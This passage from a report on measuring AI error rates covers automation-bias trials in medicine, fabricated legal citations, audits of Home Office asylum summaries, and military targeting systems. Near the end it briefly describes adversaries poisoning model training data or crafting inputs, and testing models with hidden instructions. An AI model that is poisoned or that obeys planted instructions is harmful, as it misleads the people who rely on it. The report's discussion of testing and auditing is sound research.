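*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, designed mainly to measure patient outcomes. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed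 the direction of the difference because patients were spread unevenly across clinics and groups. For example, one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group.

Experts again rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes as better. The two results are compatible because most patients in primary care recover even when their treatment is imperfect. When raters find treatment errors in about half of visits but treatment fails in only 2%, removing some errors can't prevent many failures.

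The experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They considered 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%.

### Automation bias and planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where clinicians follow wrong advice despite having contradictory information, and errors of omission, where clinicians fail to act because the tool did not prompt them to.

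A good model makes too few mistakes to study easily, so researchers add some deliberately. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Error rate, right suggestion | Error rate, wrong suggestion |
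|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% |

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's advice. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. That half gave the wrong leading diagnosis in 23.9% of cases, compared with 9.5% for the other half. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

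The 14-percentage-point gap is an average across altered and unaltered cases. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the gap on the altered cases was about 29 points. But no group worked without advice, so this figure combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, in which 72 physicians received advice with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on the average judgement of three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the researchers planted the errors, the result is more informative about physicians than about ChatGPT-5.1.

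Advice can also change the failure direction. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. When right and wrong feedback were counted together, the students' accuracy rose by 4.4 points, but it fell by 3.4 points on images that showed disease, which means they missed disease more often.

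### Errors caught, passed on and added

A trial can sort errors by recording the advice, the final decision and what the person would have decided alone:

- A caught error is wrong advice that the person overrules with a right decision.
- A passed error is wrong advice that the person repeats in the final decision.
- An added error is a wrong decision by someone who would have been right without the tool.

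When a person accepts a model's error, the model has added an error only if the person would have been right working alone. Otherwise, it has only failed to help.

The results of *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* allow most of this split for a narrow tool. Examiners used it to assess Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The published shares imply roughly this table:

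| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis right | 69% | 5% (caught) |
| Final diagnosis wrong | 16% (good advice ignored) | 10% (passed on) |

The examiners caught about a third of the tool's errors, but they overruled correct advice in far more cases than they caught errors. Their final diagnoses were right in 74% of cases, compared with 85% for the tool's advice.

Researchers can find errors that a model's advice adds by asking participants for an answer before showing them the advice. Cheng, Chan and colleagues did this in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), with 162 people who reported medical training and questions from the US medical licensing exam. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after participants read a model's analysis. The table shows answer changes as a share of all trials with four of the eight models.

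| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 3 8B SFT | 15.1% | 6.6% |

With only about 117 trials per model on average, the zero for Gemini could easily hide a true rate of 1% or 2%.

Only 36% of participants who began with a wrong answer corrected it when the model was right. Among those who began with a right answer, 10% abandoned it when the model was wrong, and 6% did so even when the model was right. One participant gave up a right answer about cervical cancer after fixing on a single phrase in the analysis. But people sometimes change their minds regardless of what they read, so the trial also needed a group that reconsidered without advice.

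Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, with or without advice from GPT-4. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses gave the same wrong answer in 63% to 80% of cases. The rate was about 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning. That group was also 12 percentage points more accurate overall than radiologists without advice. These rates of agreement are based on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format. They also don't prove that the advice caused the errors, because the radiologists may have made some of them without it.

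*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that runs on GPT-4o in 260 consultations between 13 Spanish physicians and simulated patients. In some consultations the assistant's suggestions were hidden from the physician, to measure how often physicians reach the same wrong diagnosis on their own. When the assistant was wrong, physicians gave a matching diagnosis in 56% of cases if they could see its suggestions and in 39% if they could not. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the assistant's influence than the 56% figure, but it was not statistically significant. The right diagnosis was among the physicians' top three in 75% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62% of those without. The company that makes the assistant took part in the study.

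### How reliance changes over time

A clinician may come to trust a tool too much, or learn to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such assistance had dealt with the effects of repeated use. They divide the overall effect into two parts:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

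Suppose doctors who have never had a tool make 20 errors per 100 cases, doctors using it for the first time make 14, and doctors who have used it for months make 17. The immediate effect is −6, the habituation effect is +3, and the overall effect is −3. If the regular users make 23 errors per 100 cases on a day when the tool is down, they have also lost skill, because they make three more errors than doctors who never had it.

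Cusacovich and colleagues switched the tool on and off from case to case, which can bias the result because earlier advice may affect later unaided decisions. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. Clinicians at Penda showed early signs of learning from the tool. The share of visits that started with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the warnings, and stayed at 45% to 50% among the others.

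### Cost, delay and realism

In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, senior author of the Oxford trial, compares tests with real users to clinical trials of new medicines. Unlike a medicine, which stays the same after its trial, a model may be out of date before the results appear. The Oxford results came out 16 months after the last participant finished. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark" for one version of a model.

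Trials with the public could avoid much of the delay. Bean and colleagues collected all their answers in under eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for the 1,298 in the analysis. A developer could afford to repeat such a trial for every major release. Trials of patient outcomes are much harder to repeat. Running the model at Penda cost four US cents per patient, but detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

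Simulated users are cheaper still, but they were a poor substitute for people in the Oxford study. When a language model played the patient, it chose the right course of action in 57% of conversations, compared with about 43% for people. Its results for each scenario only weakly predicted people's choices of action and did not predict which conditions people would name.

Volunteers are better stand-ins, but imperfect. The Oxford participants were not ill or frightened. Those in the licensing-exam experiment started at 45.7% accuracy on questions with a pass mark of around 60%, so many of them probably knew less than a practising doctor. The mammogram and X-ray results suggest that novices follow wrong advice more readily than experienced staff, although wrong advice badly misled even very experienced radiologists.

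The Pakistani trial allowed 12.5 minutes per case and the median consultation at Penda took 11 minutes, so time pressure was not obviously lower in the trial. But no patient's health was at stake in the trial, and wrong advice was far more common than it should be in practice. Frequent errors may put participants on their guard, while a clinician who sees one bad suggestion in 25 may stop checking. To estimate the effect of wrong advice in a clinic from a trial with planted errors, an evaluator has to multiply the trial's result by how often the advice is wrong in the clinic. If 4% of advice is wrong, and wrong advice raises the chance of a wrong diagnosis by 29 percentage points, it adds about 1.2 wrong diagnoses per 100 cases. This calculation assumes clinicians are equally vigilant in both settings, and it is unsafe to apply it to much more hurried decisions, such as those in military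 targeting.

Automation bias may be weaker in some real settings. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot assessed real patients before they saw a specialist. An analysis of the specialists' notes could not reliably distinguish consultations with the chatbot's assessment from those without it, which is evidence against wholesale copying. The assessments, whether right or wrong, therefore had no detectable effect on the specialists' diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

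## What records from live use show, and the dispute over military targeting

In a trial, researchers choose the cases and the users. Once a system is in ordinary use, evidence about its errors comes from incident records and audits. Incident records list failures that somebody noticed and reported, so they give a count but not an error rate. In an audit, checkers examine a random sample of outputs, whether or not anybody complained about them, and can calculate an error rate because they know how many outputs they examined.

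### Fabricated citations in court filings

In April 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin started a database of court decisions about filings that contain AI-generated falsehoods, mostly citations of nonexistent cases. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. With a few exceptions, it covers only cases in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the total number of fake citations is necessarily larger.

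The number of recorded cases depends on how many filings people prepare with AI, what share of those contain false material, and what share of the false ones a court notices and writes about. Nobody knows the first or the third. Suppose courts write about 400 such filings in a quarter. If people used AI for a million filings and courts wrote about 80% of the false ones, there were 500 false filings, an error rate of 0.05%. If people used AI for 100,000 filings and courts wrote about 2% of the false ones, there were 20,000, an error rate of 20%.

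Sources also differ on the trend. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an accelerating problem, because the database recorded 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. Robert reports a decline during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Both accounts can be true if cases peaked early in the year. The latest figures may also rise as more decisions reach the database.

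Charlotin largely credits the decline to better models and tools. That is plausible, but the count would also fall if lawyers became more careful or if judges stopped writing about fake citations. He also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. That is a reasonable view of the burden on the courts, but a lawyer cannot tell from the count how often an AI research tool will be wrong.

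The record is also biased in the kinds of error it contains. Legal Reader cites an analysis of 3,609 errors in which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Misdescriptions are probably more common than the record shows, because checking that a case exists does not reveal them.

Incident records still prove that a failure can happen and show investigators what to look for, as the wrongful arrests that followed face searches did. To estimate an error rate, a court could check every citation in 1,000 randomly chosen recent filings.

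### AI summaries in asylum cases

The UK Home Office gives asylum caseworkers a tool that summarises transcripts of applicants' interviews. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, says in its critical report *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that the tool runs on GPT-4o. The Home Office has checked the tool's output twice, once in a pilot and once in live use.

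In the pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it. The minister Alex Norris (2026) told Parliament in *Asylum* that they removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The test group logged 334 cases, so the 9% is probably based on a few hundred summaries and has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Because the specialists had removed these summaries, caseworkers in the pilot were judging a better product than the one in use now. Even so, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That is probably six people, because the main user survey had only 26 responses.

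The tool went into operation in April 2026. Home Office experts checked 203 summaries between April and July, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. At the first stage, 22% failed, and at a second stage, 30 of 56 failed.

Open Rights Group reads these results as failure rates of 22% and 15% (30 of 203). The overall failure rate depends on how the two stages were combined. About 45 summaries failed the first stage, so at least 11 of the 56 at the second stage had passed the first. If the experts re-examined all 45 and the second verdict replaced the first, 15% failed overall. If a summary had to pass both stages, between 22% and 37% failed.

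A rate of 22% would be clearly worse than the pilot's 9%, while a rate of 15% would be at the edge of what chance could explain. Both comparisons are valid only if the experts chose the 203 summaries at random and "fail" meant the same as "inaccurate or incomplete" did in the pilot. The published record does not show whether either condition was met.

Open Rights Group also objects that the experts checked only 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the number of cases in it, rather than their share of the total. A sample of 203 is large enough to show that something is wrong. If it was representative, between 10,000 and 16,000 summaries were unfit for use in those four months.

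The pilot's sample of 203 summaries is too small, however, to show whom the errors affect. If it covered ten nationalities equally, each would have about 20 summaries, and a 22% failure rate among those would have a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points. Open Rights Group points out that nobody has published how the pilot's errors were distributed by nationality, language or complexity.

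A flawed summary may not lead to a wrong decision. In a second answer to Parliament, Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and that the Home Office regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions. If every caseworker read everything, a summary that left out a death threat would do little harm, though it would also save less time. Trials of automation bias give some reason to doubt that all of them do. The Home Office could test whether the summaries affect decisions by asking a second caseworker to decide a random sample of claims from the transcripts alone and comparing the two decisions.

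A second tool, which answers caseworkers' questions about country policy, now has no equivalent quality check. A minister confirmed in August that its testing had stopped. The Home Office has promised updated evaluations, and the borders inspectorate is considering an investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

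### Checking the outputs that nobody flagged

The Home Office set up an inbox for reporting errors in the policy tool and planned something similar for the summaries. An inbox collects only the errors that people notice, and omissions are harder to notice. Judged by caseworkers' reports, a tool would seem to make mostly errors of commission even if most of its errors were omissions.

Systems that raise alerts have the same problem. If staff check only the alerts, they learn how many were false but not how many cases the system missed. An audit therefore has to sample both groups. Suppose a triage model reads 100,000 messages and flags 5,000 as emergencies:

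| | Messages | Checked | Emergencies found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 200 | 120 | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 95,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 950 |

The first row gives a positive predictive value of 60%. Sensitivity needs both rows and comes to 3,000 / (3,000 + 950) = 76%. The second row is the main source of uncertainty, even though most of the checking went into it. Ten emergencies in 1,000 messages is compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%, which puts sensitivity between 63% and 87%. The hospital could narrow this range by sampling more heavily among unflagged messages that look risky and then weighting the results.

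In military targeting, it is hard to count either the software's wrong nominations or the targets it missed. After a strike, investigators may be unable to reach the site or establish who was in the building. Nobody routinely examines the objects that the software did not nominate as targets.

### Published figures for narrow targeting tools

Few accuracy figures for targeting software are public, and the three best-known ones all concern narrow decision tools.

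US forces use the Maven Smart System platform to combine intelligence from many sources and select targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, compared with 84% for human analysts. These evaluations tested image recognition, so they don't measure the error rate of the language models that Maven now includes.

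This is the most informative of the three figures because it includes a comparison with analysts, but it omits the failure direction. It doesn't show how often the error was overlooking a rocket launcher, which leaves a threat in place, or mistaking a lorry for one, which may get the driver killed. Kane and Chaudhry add that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has since closed, widened or reversed.

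The second figure comes from an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles. It performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Major General Daniel Simpson as saying that the algorithm "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". The 90% was therefore the program's confidence in its own answers, not its measured accuracy.

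This is a clear case of distribution shift, and a confidence threshold would not have caught it. Simpson blamed the training data. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the test can't show which caused the failure. More training data may be hard to get, since an air force has far fewer pictures of enemy missiles than a car company has of pedestrians.

The third figure is an estimate for Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged people in Gaza as suspected militants. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine, which reported that Lavender flagged about 37,000 people, that officers estimated its error rate at 10%, and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of that reporting.

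If the 10% means that one flagged person in ten was not a militant, it amounts to about 3,700 people. That count would exclude any militants the system missed, and it would depend on how "militant" is defined as much as on the facts. Critics of general-purpose models often mention Lavender. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) state in *Mind the Gap* that Lavender is not a general-purpose model, and they cite it as a precedent for acting on error-prone predictions.

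Narrow, long-tested tools can also fail badly in use. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, and a Pentagon advisory panel later found that operators had no way to question the system when its assumptions no longer held.

### Language models in the 2026 Iran campaign

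US forces have used machine vision in targeting since 2021, and in the 2026 war with Iran they also used language models. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes this number as ten times what was possible before Maven. The campaign included about 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

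Adding language models to Maven seems to have further increased the number of targets it can process. The journalist Katrina Manson, cited by GZERO Media (2026), reports that it could process about 1,000 targets a day before the change and 5,000 afterwards. She also warns that the pace is eroding people's ability to cross-check the results.

None of these numbers is an error rate. The court database has a count of errors but no total number of filings, while the Iran campaign has a total number of strikes but no public count of wrong identifications. Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody inside or outside the programme knows how many of Maven's identifications were correct. Outsiders can't confirm that, but the Pentagon has published no accuracy record for the campaign.

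Civilian death counts do not show how often targeting software errs. The monitoring group Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days, according to Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits*. Some of those people may have died in strikes on correctly identified military targets, and others in strikes where the software had no part in the mistake. One American strike hit a school and killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to wider failures in the US targeting system, including outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, rather than to a discrete AI error.

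An audit would need a record of what the software recommended, what the operator saw and what the commander decided. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, propose that the Pentagon require such logs. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers weapons that select or engage targets themselves, but not software that recommends targets to people. With complete logs, investigators could check a random sample of recommended targets, including those that commanders rejected, against later intelligence.

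### Can a general-purpose model be tested for targeting?

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial foundation models, their term for general-purpose models, may be impossible to secure well enough for military use, and that militaries may have to keep them away from military systems altogether. An enemy can plant text or images on the web that change how a model behaves once developers train on them, or craft inputs that make a finished model fail. Military safety standards also require a developer to trace every component to its source, which nobody can do for all the data and human labour behind a commercial model.

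This is a serious problem for any measured error rate, because results on a random sample of inputs do not predict results on inputs that an enemy has chosen. A model might be right on 99% of ordinary pictures, but an enemy who discovers what the other 1% have in common can produce more of them. Crafted inputs also fool narrow image-recognition models, so that part of the argument does not favour older tools. The point about untraceable training data counts more heavily against general-purpose models. A military that trained its own model could trace the data, but Khlaaf and colleagues expect such a model to remain inaccurate and open to some of the same attacks.

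Kane and Chaudhry think that testing is possible and that the Pentagon is neglecting it. They want independent centres to measure each new version against human analysts on classified operational data, as the 18th Airborne Corps did in 2024. The centres would also try to make the model invent facts, attack it with hidden instructions, and study how carefully operators check its output at wartime speed. In their view, security approval of a network can be quick and provisional, but a model should not be used in targeting if its accuracy has never been demonstrated against analysts.

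*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) rejects average human performance as the yardstick for military AI because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. One model that errs in 16% of cases might misread every building of a certain type on the same day, while a hundred analysts with the same error rate will make many different mistakes. The paper argues that military AI should instead meet limits on acceptable harm like those society sets for other dangerous technologies. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths per million people a year and a design target of 0.1.

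But a commander choosing between analysts and a model needs to know which is more accurate, and a fixed limit alone is not enough to determine that. A military could require a system to meet both standards. A system that scored 60% where analysts scored 84% would fail the comparison with analysts even if no one had agreed on a limit.

A centre with a labelled collection ready could test each new image-recognition model within days of its release. If analysts and the model are each right about 84% of the time, the test needs about 2,600 independent images for each to measure the difference to within two percentage points. The number of versions is a bigger burden than the time each test takes. The Pentagon now authorises eight suppliers for its most secret networks, so if each released a model every three months, the centres would have 32 to test each year. Meanwhile, the Pentagon cut the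 staff of its operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, Kane and Chaudhry report.

A ranked list of targets is much harder to test than a labelled picture, because each entry may depend on intercepted calls, old maps and a judgement about military value. Shoker and Dorsey therefore argue that states should test the model together with its data, interface, operators, chain of command and pace of work, and prove before deployment that the whole system can comply with the laws of war. A model that does acceptably on a fixed test may perform very differently when officers have seconds to judge each of thousands of outputs.

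The results from medicine support them, since people working with a model can have a much higher or lower error rate than the model alone. To measure this for targeting, organisers could hide real equipment, decoys and civilian sites on a training range, give the resulting intelligence to a full targeting staff, and count the civilian sites the staff approved and the real targets they missed. Such an exercise would be slow and expensive, and a new model could make its results out of date. It would also lack a real enemy who adapts and the fear of a real war. The error rate it measured would still be far better evidence than any now public.

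In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to judging "military AI" as a single category. Facial recognition software, software that merges sensor data and a language model that drafts briefings have different weaknesses, so a criticism of one may not apply to another. On this view, Lavender's disputed 10% error rate is not evidence about Claude, and a model unfit to nominate targets may still be fit to translate captured documents.

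That advice is sound, but it is hard to follow when the product accepts any question. An officer with access to a language model can ask it to translate a document and then ask which building to strike. Testers can characterise a model for a specific use only if the software confines it to that use. Identifying vehicles in satellite pictures is a narrow enough task that testers can measure two error rates under known conditions. They cannot do this for nominating targets from all available intelligence, at least until someone defines a correct nomination and collects a large set of cases with agreed answers.

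The Pentagon holds that waiting is also dangerous. Its January 2026 strategy requires the forces to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the command running the campaign, said that humans will always make the final decision to shoot, while AI does in seconds work that took hours or days. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), who want to extend such software to other work, including ammunition supply, report in *Beyond Targeting* that 20 people using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that had needed 2,000 in 2003.

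People working without modern AI have also made terrible mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. If new software would prevent such errors, more people will die from them the longer testing delays its use. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also favour deploying tools in command centres during real operations, where engineers can learn quickly from the people who use them. Even Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone sooner.

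However, the evidence for this case concerns speed and staffing, not accuracy. A team that shrinks from 2,000 people to 20 also loses people who might have noticed a mistake. Shoker and Dorsey make the same point about an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Officers could use the time saved for further checks, which would protect civilians, or for more targets. Anyone who claims that faster adoption saves lives needs an error rate to show it.

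### Where the law asks for error rates

American judges have asked about error rates since 1993, when the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. The decision lists a method's "known or potential rate of error" among the factors a federal judge should consider before admitting an expert's scientific evidence. It sets no maximum rate, and a judge may admit evidence from a method whose error rate is uncertain if other factors support it.

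A party might try to avoid this test by presenting a machine's output without an expert. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would hold such evidence to the same reliability requirements as expert testimony, with an exemption for simple scientific instruments. A committee of the federal judiciary published the draft for comment in August 2025. Under the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

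Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is more direct, requiring high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which measures of accuracy they used. The Act does not define "appropriate", and a provider could comply by giving a single accuracy figure that does not show in which direction the system fails. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as asylum.

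The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not have required an error rate for any of the targeting systems above. The laws of war require commanders to take feasible precautions to verify targets and spare civilians, but they set no numerical limit on errors. Shoker and Dorsey argue that better technology can raise the standard for precautions, since a military that could check more carefully has less excuse for not doing so.
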